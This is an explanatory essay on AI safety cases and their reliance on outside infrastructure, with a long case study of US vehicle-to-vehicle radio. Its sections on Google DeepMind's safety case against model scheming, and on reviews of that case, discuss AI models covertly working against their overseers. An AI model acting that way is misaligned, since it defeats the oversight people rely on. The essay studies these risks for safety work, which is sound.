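# AI safety cases that rely on infrastructure nobody has built

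## What is a safety case, and when does it depend on outside infrastructure?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write them to show regulators, and themselves, that they understand the dangers of what they run. Since 2024, researchers and companies have begun to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. Some of these arguments concern only the system and its maker. Others depend on infrastructure that somebody else must build, such as a radio network between cars or a public register of AI agents, and do not hold until it exists, even if the written argument is complete.

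*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's illustrative sketch, the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence (test results, expert consultations, reports from people hired to attack the system) supports the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds: which model, who has access to it, with which safeguards, and for how long.

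The developer bears the burden of proof. A reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer's arguments convince them otherwise. To make a safety case, a developer that has followed every rule must still explain why following those rules makes the system safe enough.

### Where the practice comes from

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Previously, regulators wrote design rules and checked that operators complied. Under the new approach, the regulator set a goal, and the operator, who knew the plant best, had to show how it would meet that goal. Other British industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the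 Clapham rail crash around the same time, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

There is less evidence that safety cases work than their wide use suggests. Habli and colleagues concede that industries have mostly adopted them because the idea looks sound, and critics have long pointed to the lack of robust studies. People also sometimes produce the safety case document without doing the thinking it is supposed to record. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to this problem.

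### Claims, arguments, evidence

A safety case starts with one broad claim. The author breaks it into narrower claims that would together make it true, and keeps breaking those down until a piece of evidence can settle each one. In a textbook example, the broad claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. Two claims support it: the designers have dealt with every hazard they identified, and they have developed the software to a standard that suits those hazards. The first of these breaks down into a claim for each hazard. One is that the designers have eliminated hazard 1, and the evidence is formal verification (a mathematical proof about the design). Another is that hazard 2 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per year.

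Engineers usually draw a safety case's argument as a diagram. One common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its reference text is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", drawn as a rectangle, and a piece of evidence is a "solution", drawn as a circle. A parallelogram between them can hold the "strategy", which explains how the lower claims together support the higher one. The other common notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has nearly the same structure but uses plainer names.

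A safety case can easily omit the argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to a published AI example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A test result only describes what happened in the test, so a safety case also needs an argument for why the result would hold in the real world.

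### Why an assumption can escape scrutiny

GSN has a separate symbol for an assumption, which SCSC defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The author must support a claim or mark it with a hollow diamond, which shows that the line of argument is still undeveloped. An assumption needs neither, so the diagram can stop there and look complete. It also applies to everything beneath the point where the author attaches it, without being repeated, so a reader who studies a branch five levels down may never see the assumption that the branch depends on.

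This is harmless for statements that nobody disputes, and every argument needs some of those. It is riskier for a *dependency*, which is anything outside the system that must exist and work for a claim to hold. If the author presents "other cars broadcast their position" as a claim, a reviewer will ask for the figures, but if it is presented as an assumption, the reviewer may read it as a description of the setting. The present tense makes this mistake easier because the wording is the same whether the network exists or is only hoped for.

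A dependency can be buried deeper, in the "context" boxes that GSN diagrams use to point to background information. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon (2014) found that the definitions allowed several readings of what such a box commits the author to, and that in some published arguments the boxes act as unstated premises. One box reads "System has no common mode failures", which means that no single cause can disable several components at once, a large assumption misfiled as context.

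The AI literature differs on whether a safety case may assume its dependencies or must argue for them. Buhl and colleagues list assumptions under the scope of the case, and the effectiveness of the safeguards may be one of them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) makes "justify deployment assumptions" a separate step, which the developer has to complete before going any further. Its examples of such assumptions are that no human can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and that companies with permission to modify the model will follow the terms of service. Justifying assumptions is more work, and the second example would be hard to prove. It still seems the better habit for dependencies, because a decision-maker needs to know how hard they are to prove.

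### Defeaters

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, such as "the network does not exist." The author must answer it or openly accept it. A defeater can challenge the claim itself, the evidence, or the reasoning that connects them. In GSN, a critic can attach a counter-claim or counter-evidence to any element, including assumptions, and a cross marks an element that has failed the challenge.

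*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small fragment of an argument that a model is incapable of giving dangerous help to cyberattackers. It treats the fragment's seven components as independent and all necessary, so 95% confidence in the overall claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each component ($0.993^7 \approx 0.95$). If one of the seven were a piece of infrastructure with a 50% chance of existing when the system goes into use, confidence in the overall claim would fall to about 48% ($0.5 \times 0.993^6 \approx 0.48$). Even certainty about the other six would raise it only to 50%.

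Barrett and colleagues caution that their figures are specific to this chain-like structure, and that several diverse lines of support for the same claim might do better. For infrastructure, this matters because a safety case depends much less on a network when it is one of three ways to prevent a crash than when it is the only way.

### Safety cases in frontier AI since 2024

Clymer and colleagues published their framework in March 2024, and Buhl and colleagues followed in October. Feakins and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda that year, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing risk. A safety case concerns a single system. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety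 Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025.

Feakins and colleagues argue that an AI safety case typically justifies a finished model at release, while in older fields the case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the operator retires the system. Aircraft are safe because of the decisions engineers make throughout that process, and a test flight without a crash is a small part of the argument for their safety.

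By late 2026 the leading companies were still some way from producing full safety cases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. Full safety cases remained "an aspirational north star". 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, adds that OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each case, each with the power to veto the run.

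Governments can increasingly ask to see companies' safety evidence, but they let the companies set much of the standard for it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documentation from makers of general-purpose models. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that the providers' own criteria still partly determine what compliance and safety mean. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies the power to verify that evidence. Britain, where the safety case began, has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of safety evidence before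 release and the lack of independent verification among ten critical gaps. For now, whoever writes an AI safety case largely decides what to record as an assumption.

### Outside infrastructure and how far it has got

*Outside infrastructure* is a shared technical or institutional system that reduces risk but that the developer making the safety case neither builds nor controls. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, an AI assistant monitors for misuse and alerts the developer's staff. This is not outside infrastructure, because the developer runs it and can test it. Clymer and colleagues give the example of companies that follow the terms of service. The developer doesn't control these companies, but their compliance isn't a shared system. A registry in which anyone can look up who is responsible for an AI agent meets the full definition.

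For most arguments it is not enough that the infrastructure exists somewhere. They need *coverage*, the share of the relevant vehicles, files, chips or agents that it reaches. *Arrival* is the point at which the infrastructure reaches the coverage and reliability that the safety case assumes. If the system goes into use before then, the case has a *missing dependency*, whatever the press releases say. Four steps describe the way there:

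1. **Proposed.** Someone has argued for the infrastructure in a paper, a bill or a speech, and there is no agreed design.
2. **Specified.** A published standard or rule sets out the design in enough detail for engineers to build it.
3. **Partly deployed.** People use it in earnest, at less than the assumed coverage or reliability.
4. **Operating at the coverage assumed.** It has arrived.

Whether infrastructure has reached the last step depends on what the safety case requires. A network that reliably reaches 40% of cars is enough for a case that requires 30% coverage, but not for one that requires 95%. Infrastructure can also move back down the scale if money runs out or a government drops a mandate.

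### Taking the dependency away

Picture a driverless car coming up to a junction where a building blocks the view. Its maker (the example is invented) argues as follows:

- **Claim 1.** The car is acceptably safe at blind junctions. This holds if claims 2 and 3 both hold.
- **Claim 2.** The car stops in time for any vehicle that its cameras can see. *Evidence:* track tests.
- **Claim 3.** The car stops in time for any vehicle hidden behind the building. *Evidence:* tests in which a hidden vehicle sent a radio message and the car braked.
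- **Assumption, attached to claim 3.** Other vehicles broadcast their position and speed by radio.

If the assumption is false and no other vehicle on the road has a transmitter, claim 2 still holds, because the cameras don't depend on the radio. The evidence for claim 3 is also still valid, since the car did brake when the message came and would do so again. But that evidence no longer supports the claim, because on a real street no message comes. Claim 3 therefore fails, and claim 1 fails with it. A critic who went through the test reports would find nothing wrong with them. SCSC warns that it is all too easy to challenge valid evidence when the fault lies in what the author infers from it.

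Suppose instead that one vehicle in three has a transmitter. The car is safer than it would be with no network, but claim 3 is still false because it covers *any* hidden vehicle. If the maker limited claim 3 to vehicles that broadcast, it would be true but far too weak to support claim 1.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, ran into the same problem with a published argument. They imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and they built on Google DeepMind's argument that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly working against the people in charge of it). DeepMind had made that claim for use inside Google, where it could assume Google's own oversight. The robotics company would get the model without that oversight. The researchers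 withdrew the inherited step about oversight for lack of evidence and began designing controls for the company itself. Their draft lists eighteen defeaters, of which they had resolved one.

A safety case can also depend on one company's internal oversight, which is hardly shared infrastructure but is just as hard to spot from outside. Suppliers in the car and rail industries tell their customers which conditions a component's safety claim depends on. Barrett and colleagues found that frontier AI developers do not currently supply component safety cases, so each customer has to work out the dependencies alone.

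## Which arguments about AI risk rely on infrastructure the developer does not control?

Many arguments about AI risk hold that a model does not have to be safe against every misuse by itself if society can block the later steps towards harm. For example, after a model writes a convincing fraudulent email, a criminal still has to send it, an employee has to fall for it, and the criminal has to find something worth stealing. People other than the model's developer can step in at each of these points.

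*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm leads to a wider impact. Developers mostly act on the first two steps, by training models to refuse requests, filtering inputs and outputs, or limiting who gets access.

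Bernardi and colleagues call protection at the later steps *adaptation*, and sort it into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly to attempt, for example by making a company's employee contact details harder to find. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, through staff training or warnings about suspicious emails. Remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds. For example, a company could plant false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less to buyers.

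### Why the later steps carry so much weight

The chances along the path multiply:

$$P(\text{impact}) = P(\text{use}) \times P(\text{initial harm} \mid \text{use}) \times P(\text{impact} \mid \text{initial harm})$$

Suppose people make 1,000 dangerous attempts a year with a model's help (all figures here are invented). Outside defences stop 90% of them and outside remedies contain 80% of the rest, which leaves 20 with serious consequences. Without this protection, the developer would have to prevent 98% of the attempts to get the same result. Outside protection can therefore save a developer a lot of work, but if the developer skips that work and the protection turns out not to exist, all 1,000 attempts have serious consequences, fifty times the number in the safety case.

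The middle term is easy to get wrong because it is the success rate of only the people who reach that step. Someone skilled enough to trick a model's filters is probably also better than average at getting past a company's security staff, so defences that stop 90% of ordinary criminals may stop far fewer of the people who get this far.

Bernardi and colleagues have good reasons for not relying entirely on the model to prevent harm. Training gets cheaper every year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Governments would struggle to supervise ever-smaller developers, and some developers will release models without safeguards even if others don't. Anyone who has a model's weights can often remove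 its safeguards cheaply. Restrictions also hurt legitimate users, such as students who are blocked from learning virology by a filter meant to stop terrorists.

They also point to Britain, where collisions between cars and pedestrians rose and then fell, partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns. This shows that societies adapt to dangerous technology with effort, but the cars were already on the road while collisions were rising.

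### Who relies on society to adapt, and who objects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that alignment is one part of a broad portfolio and that resilience "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to have defences that work even when a model is misaligned or in the wrong hands. Developers have begun to write in similar terms. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written for the US federal government, describes resilience as something no single actor can build alone.

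None of this is evidence that the defences exist. Bernardi and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about the merits of the measures they list, and Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence today. A developer that cited either work to justify a release would be relying on an argument that the protections should be built.

The resilience position also has a tension over timing. Kapoor and colleagues hold that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. If they are right, many harms will arrive slowly, which gives defenders time. But the defences also depend on organisational change, so they may also arrive slowly. A lone criminal can start using a new model the afternoon it is released, while a hospital has to find a budget, test the new software and train its staff. Slow institutional change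 therefore delays harms that depend on institutions, such as a careless government department handing its decisions to AI, more than it delays harms that one determined person can cause.

Critics of the AI companies want the protections in place first. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that a developer should estimate the total risk it imposes on society and halt when that risk exceeds the expected benefits. They also ask how much risk remains "after all available mitigations are applied". On a plain reading, "available" excludes protections that nobody has built, so a developer could not count them when estimating the remaining risk.

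Khlaaf and Myers West object on different grounds in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They write that a safety case traditionally covers one particular use in one described setting. A general-purpose model has no such setting, and "society will adapt" does not describe one. They also object that AI companies now decide for themselves how much risk the public should bear, whereas elected representatives, regulators and expert bodies decided this for nuclear power. A company that leaves part of the risk for society to absorb has made that decision on society's behalf.

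The best reply to these critics is that waiting has drawbacks and that one company's caution may achieve little. Anthropic makes this reply in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company conceded in July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company has since paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up.

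### Protections already counted

A developer can rely on an outside protection by counting it among today's defences, promising it for later, or recommending that others build it while the developer releases its models. The first is the most serious, because the stated level of risk is wrong if the protection is missing.

The summary for known types of chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists only protections that Anthropic itself appears to run. They include filters that block dangerous requests, controls against theft of the model's weights, and manual vetting of users exempted from the filters. Six months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded its February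 verdict. Anthropic could check these filters and switch them on because they were its own, whereas a developer that relies on someone else's protection is less likely to notice that it is off.

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind relies partly on ordinary workplace oversight to argue that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. It reasons that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, so a model would need the same skill. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes this premise. The reviewers found little support for it beyond a short paragraph about how well companies have supervised their staff in the past.

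Ordinary checks have missed damaging software changes that nobody was trying to hide. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems.

Anthropic's security recommendations come closer to counting shared infrastructure. For more capable models, Anthropic suggests that developers protect their weights to roughly RAND SL4, a demanding security standard. The exact level depends on the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible governance regime". In the most demanding version, for models that can automate research, developers inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats. This is a sound way to give credit for a regime that doesn't exist yet, because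 the lower requirement applies only once the regime exists. A credible regime would presumably need some way to check on its members, such as compute monitoring.

A risk estimate can also depend on a protection that nobody wrote down. Anthropic writes on its Frontier Red Team pages that the difficulty of obtaining biological materials used to be a "passive" defence against biological weapons. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised laboratory kits may have weakened that defence. If so, an older estimate that assumed this difficulty would now be too low, even if the model had not changed.

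### Protections promised for later

Some promises concern the developer's own work. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to find weaknesses in its filters better than all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. It controlled the staff, the budget and the test, and according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on 6 October.

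Developers can only make looser promises about protections that others must provide. For models that could help experts create novel biological weapons, Anthropic says it will identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, write policy recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats early, and share them with policymakers. Anthropic could keep this promise without anyone building a detection system. In a safety case, it could cite the recommendations as something it has done, but it could not claim any reduction in risk until someone acts on them.

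Another of Anthropic's promises depends more directly on outsiders. The company says in its policy that it will work towards having independent organisations review its risk reports and publish their comments. It can invite reviewers, but it can't create a profession of experienced, independent AI auditors by itself.

### Protections recommended to others

Since version 3.0 of February 2026, Anthropic's framework has also listed, in separate columns, what the company plans to do and what the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the older policy presented some of these recommendations as commitments that Anthropic would keep whatever its competitors did.

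Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out the recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all frontier developers. They would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Anthropic has promised to meet the recommendations itself in certain circumstances, such as having a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Meanwhile, it has kept releasing models for most of the year. In February, it judged that its development and deployment to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

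Separating the columns is more honest than promising what one company can't deliver, and it makes clear that the industry-wide protections are missing. But it changes the argument from claiming that a release is safe enough to claiming that it adds little to the risk others already create, which Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis. Under that analysis, weak protection elsewhere makes a release look better. Anthropic seems aware of this danger. When such an analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's policy requires explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

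### Screening DNA orders

Someone who has learned from a model how to make a dangerous virus still needs the genetic material. Companies that synthesise DNA to order can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with known threats and checking who the customer is. Screening could stop an attack even after every safeguard on the model had failed.

In the United States, screening is only partly deployed. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, finds that it "does not bind the full private market". Even a small gap matters, because a persistent attacker can look for a supplier that does not screen orders.

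In September, Gounder (2026) described in *Anthropic report* how Anthropic had found five cases of scientists using its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them voluntarily. Gounder, a physician, warns that no legal safeguards back up that choice, and points to gaps in DNA screening and in the federal rules for risky research. Because these users were scientists, they may well have had skills and equipment that a novice would lack. Screening is most valuable against people like them, and it is the protection that a safety case can least safely assume is in place.

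### Fixing software flaws

Developers often argue that a model that finds security flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find and repair the flaws first. In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) credits people using Claude with finding more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software "before attackers could exploit them".

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until a maintainer writes a fix and users install it. The 33,000 figure counts flaws found, so a safety case that assumed defenders would repair most of them promptly would need separate evidence of the repairs. Open-source maintainers, whom the model's developer does not control, must make some of those repairs.

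Speeding up repairs can itself cause outages. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) summarises a report that bank executives and the US National Security Agency, speaking privately to Congress, blamed recent outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. A security update also caused the earlier CrowdStrike crash. Coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of this protection, because maintainers could fix every flaw within a day and still leave the public worse off if enough of the fixes broke something.

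### Finding outside auditors

Outside auditors are part of the answer to critics who distrust safety cases written by the developer, but few are available. Anthropic says that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for the review it wants, and calls its own approach an experiment. It is looking for reviewers who know how tests of AI models can mislead, who have no financial interest in the company, and whose livelihood doesn't depend entirely on AI companies. Few people are likely to meet all these requirements, since the relevant experience mostly comes from working with AI companies.

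The reviews done so far have been useful. In May 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also found that the argument left out the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research well before fully automating it.

Independence, access to confidential information and agreed standards look harder to supply than reviewers' time. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's safety case, or roughly four person-months in all. If six companies each published a report every three to six months, as Anthropic plans to, and each report needed four reviews of that size, the work would occupy 16 to 32 full-time reviewers. That is a rough guess, but even several times as many people would be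 a small profession.

A developer can also have reviewers available and not use them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but did not.

### How well developers state what they depend on

A missing dependency does less harm if the developer states it plainly, because readers can then check it. Published evidence suggests that developers seldom do this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would reach 54%, so companies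 could close much of the shortfall by copying what others already do.

These scores measure risk management in general, and none of the four areas they cover is about outside dependencies, but several of the findings are relevant. Companies tended to commit to "developing" protections instead of specifying them in advance. They used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions as important as a pause. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without a defined risk tolerance, nobody can work out how much of the risk reduction has to come from outside. Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written rather than what they did, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

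Collman and colleagues noticed wording that hides assumptions in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which dated from February and March 2025. They took sentences from the frameworks and added, in curly brackets, the words they thought were missing. Where DeepMind wrote of models that pose risks of severe harm, they inserted "we assess to" before "pose". The phrase "other vehicles broadcast their position" is easy to misread for the same reason, because it also presents a judgement or a hope as a fact.

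DeepMind's safety case is much more explicit than most, and its reviewers praised its clear structure and its openness about some of its own defeaters. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists basic facts about the setting that the reviewers could not establish. DeepMind had written that the case applied to "internal deployment". The reviewers couldn't tell which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose oversight. They also couldn't tell whether "internal" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search, or whether "the model" included the tools and memory that often surround one.

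DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case either. Elsewhere it had written that it is for society to decide whether a harm is severe. Society has not done so, so this part of the argument also depends on something outside the company that nobody has built. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They had only limited contact with DeepMind, which may hold internal documents that answer some of these questions. They could not establish whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research.

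Anthropic's recent reports are easier to check. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, followed by sections on limitations and on considerations outside its scope. In February, Anthropic expected major governments and other AI developers to use Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and admitted that it knew much less about how they would use it than about its own use. Those customers rely on whatever oversight they have set up themselves to keep a misaligned model in check.

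## What happened to vehicle-to-vehicle communication?

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) lets cars broadcast their position, speed and braking to one another by radio. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set aside radio spectrum for such systems in 1999. As of December 2026, no US rule requires a car to have V2V, and the federal government hopes that two carmakers will at least have committed to the current version of the radios by 2028. In the invented example above, the driverless car at the blind junction would probably still receive no signal from behind the building.

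V2V is worth following in detail because officials published forecasts that readers can now compare with what happened. The forecasts covered how many vehicles would have the radios in each year and how many lives the radios would save.

### What the cars would have broadcast

Each car would send out short "basic safety messages" with its speed, heading, brake status and similar details, and would receive the same from equipped cars nearby. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017) makes the case for adding this to cars that already have cameras and radar. In it, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that writes vehicle safety standards, proposed making V2V compulsory.

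Cameras and radar need a clear line of sight. Radio signals spread in all directions and can reach a car that is round a corner or behind a lorry. NHTSA expected a range of at least 300 metres, nearly double that of some sensors at the time. A message can also include things that a sensor detects late or not at all, such as the other driver touching the brake.

NHTSA based its estimates of the benefits on two warnings, both of which require the driver to react in time. Intersection Movement Assist alerts a driver when another car is approaching a junction from the side. Left Turn Assist alerts a driver who is about to turn across oncoming traffic.

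The radios needed spectrum without interference and a common standard that would let cars from different manufacturers exchange messages. The FCC allocated 75 megahertz (MHz), from 5.850 to 5.925 gigahertz, including a 10 MHz channel for crash-avoidance messages. The standard was dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi.

Cars also needed a way to tell genuine messages from fake ones. In NHTSA's design, every car would sign its messages with a digital certificate, and the cars receiving them would check the signature. A security organisation would issue the certificates, collect reports of faulty or malicious devices, and publish a list of the certificates it had revoked. A car that found its certificate on the list would stop broadcasting. To prevent insiders from tracking drivers, the design split the organisation into legally separate bodies that each held only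 some of the information.

Somebody would have had to set all this up before it was of much use to anyone. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2014), an early notice asking for public comment, NHTSA doubted that anyone would offer to run the security system without the demand that a mandate would create. Carmakers had a similar reason to wait, because the first car with a V2V radio would have no other cars to exchange messages with. NHTSA therefore predicted that without a mandate V2V would develop slowly or not at all. Even with one, it expected the radios to take 15 to 20 years to reach the vast majority of vehicles, because people keep their cars for a long time.

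### From a trial in Michigan to a proposed mandate

From August 2012 to February 2014, the Department of Transportation tested V2V on ordinary roads in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with about 3,000 vehicles and everyday drivers. Vehicles of several types could communicate with one another. Early software gave many false alarms, for example when one road crossed over another on a bridge. Manufacturers greatly reduced the false alarms by adjusting the software.

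The trial was too small to show whether V2V saves lives. About 33,000 people a year were dying on US roads, in a country with roughly 250 million light vehicles. At that rate, 3,000 vehicles would be involved in about 0.6 deaths over 18 months without V2V. NHTSA instead estimated the benefits mainly from driving simulators, and used data from the road to check some of the inputs. It acknowledged that the simulations had used fairly simple traffic and ideal weather, and had not tested drivers distracted by a phone or a passenger.

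NHTSA published its readiness report in August 2014. It estimated that the two warnings would prevent 49 to 1,083 deaths and 25,000 to 592,000 crashes a year if the whole US fleet had V2V, according to Gardner Web. The high estimate for deaths is 22 times the low one, and NHTSA called the work "very preliminary". The report also listed unresolved problems, including legal liability, privacy, signal interference and whether drivers would accept the system.

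In January 2017, NHTSA proposed to require V2V radios in all new cars and light trucks. If the final rule was issued in 2019, as NHTSA assumed, half of new vehicles would need a radio in 2021, three-quarters in 2022 and all in 2023, at a cost of about $135 to $300 per vehicle. The proposal did not require the two warnings, but NHTSA expected manufacturers to add them voluntarily because the software would cost very little once the radio was in the car.

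The proposal drew 492 comments. NHTSA said in a later notice (Federal Register, 2023) that more than 100 came from organisations, most of which broadly supported a mandate. Most of the individuals who commented were worried about hacking, privacy or the health effects of radio waves.

### How many lives, and when

NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016), which accompanied the proposal, contains the most detailed forecast. The figures below are for light vehicles and are based on the mandate taking effect in 2021.

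| Year | Vehicles with radios | Vehicles with radios and both warnings | Lives saved in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.3% | 0% | 0 |
| 2025 | 27.4% | 5.2% | 23–31 |
| 2030 | 55.8% | 33.7% | 244–332 |
| 2035 | 77.6% | 61.0% | 547–751 |
| 2040 | 90.8% | 81.2% | 789–1,087 |
| 2045 | 96.2% | 92.3% | 904–1,249 |
| 2060 | 100% | 99.8% | 987–1,365 |

The benefits of V2V would have arrived much later than the radios. In 2025, more than a quarter of vehicles would have had a radio, but V2V would have saved only a little over 2% of the lives it would eventually save each year. Few cars would have had the warnings by then, and a car can only warn its driver about another car that is broadcasting. So if the forecast was right, the failure of the mandate has led to few deaths so far, and most of the loss is still to come. If NHTSA issued the same rule in 2027 instead of 2019, the benefits forecast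 for 2030 would arrive in about 2038.

NHTSA was 90% certain that the total benefits would overtake the total costs between 2030 and 2032. To get that range, it varied the number of preventable crashes, how quickly manufacturers would adopt the warnings, how well the warnings would work and what the equipment would cost. It assumed that the rule would take effect, which is reasonable in an analysis of what a rule would do. But the same numbers aren't a forecast of how many cars would have V2V, because such a forecast would also have to account for the chance that the rule would not take effect.

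The estimates are also about warnings to human drivers, so they are weak evidence of how much a driverless car would gain. In the proposal, NHTSA asked how a car should respond when a radio message is its only evidence of danger, and whether the response should differ between a car that only warns its driver and one that takes control. A driverless car at a blind junction faces this problem. It has no driver to look again, so a false message might make it brake hard for a vehicle that isn't there.

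### How the mandate failed

NHTSA never issued the final rule. After the proposal came out, part of the industry began to support a rival radio standard, cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X). Despite its name, C-V2X can send messages from one car to another without a phone mast. But DSRC and C-V2X radios cannot receive each other's messages, so cars using different standards could not have warned each other.

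In November 2020, the FCC took 45 of the 75 MHz away from transport and opened them to unlicensed devices. According to the Federal Register notice, these were the lower 45 MHz of the band, which included the channel for crash-avoidance messages. The FCC also required 20 of the remaining 30 MHz to move from DSRC to C-V2X. NHTSA had based its technical requirements and benefit estimates on DSRC.

The FCC had already proposed letting other devices share the band when NHTSA asked for comments in 2014, and NHTSA raised the matter again in 2017. About 20 automotive organisations responded, and they generally agreed that NHTSA would have to revisit the mandate if the FCC changed the rules.

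NHTSA withdrew its proposed V2V rule, which was detailed enough for engineers to build to, in November 2023. The agency still believed that V2V held "tremendous promise", but it did not think it could reasonably revise the proposal at that time. It said it would need to do significant analysis before deciding whether a V2V standard was appropriate at all.

### Why the forecasts agreed and were both wrong

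*The Impact of a Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications Rulemaking* (Bayless, Guan and colleagues, 2016) predicted that 60% of all vehicles, or 146 million, would have DSRC equipment by 2029, close to NHTSA's forecast of 55.8% for 2030. Bayless and colleagues worked for ITS America, an association that promotes technology in transport. NHTSA counted the radios that manufacturers would put in new cars, while Bayless and colleagues also expected owners of older cars to buy add-on devices, eventually at about twice the rate of factory installations.

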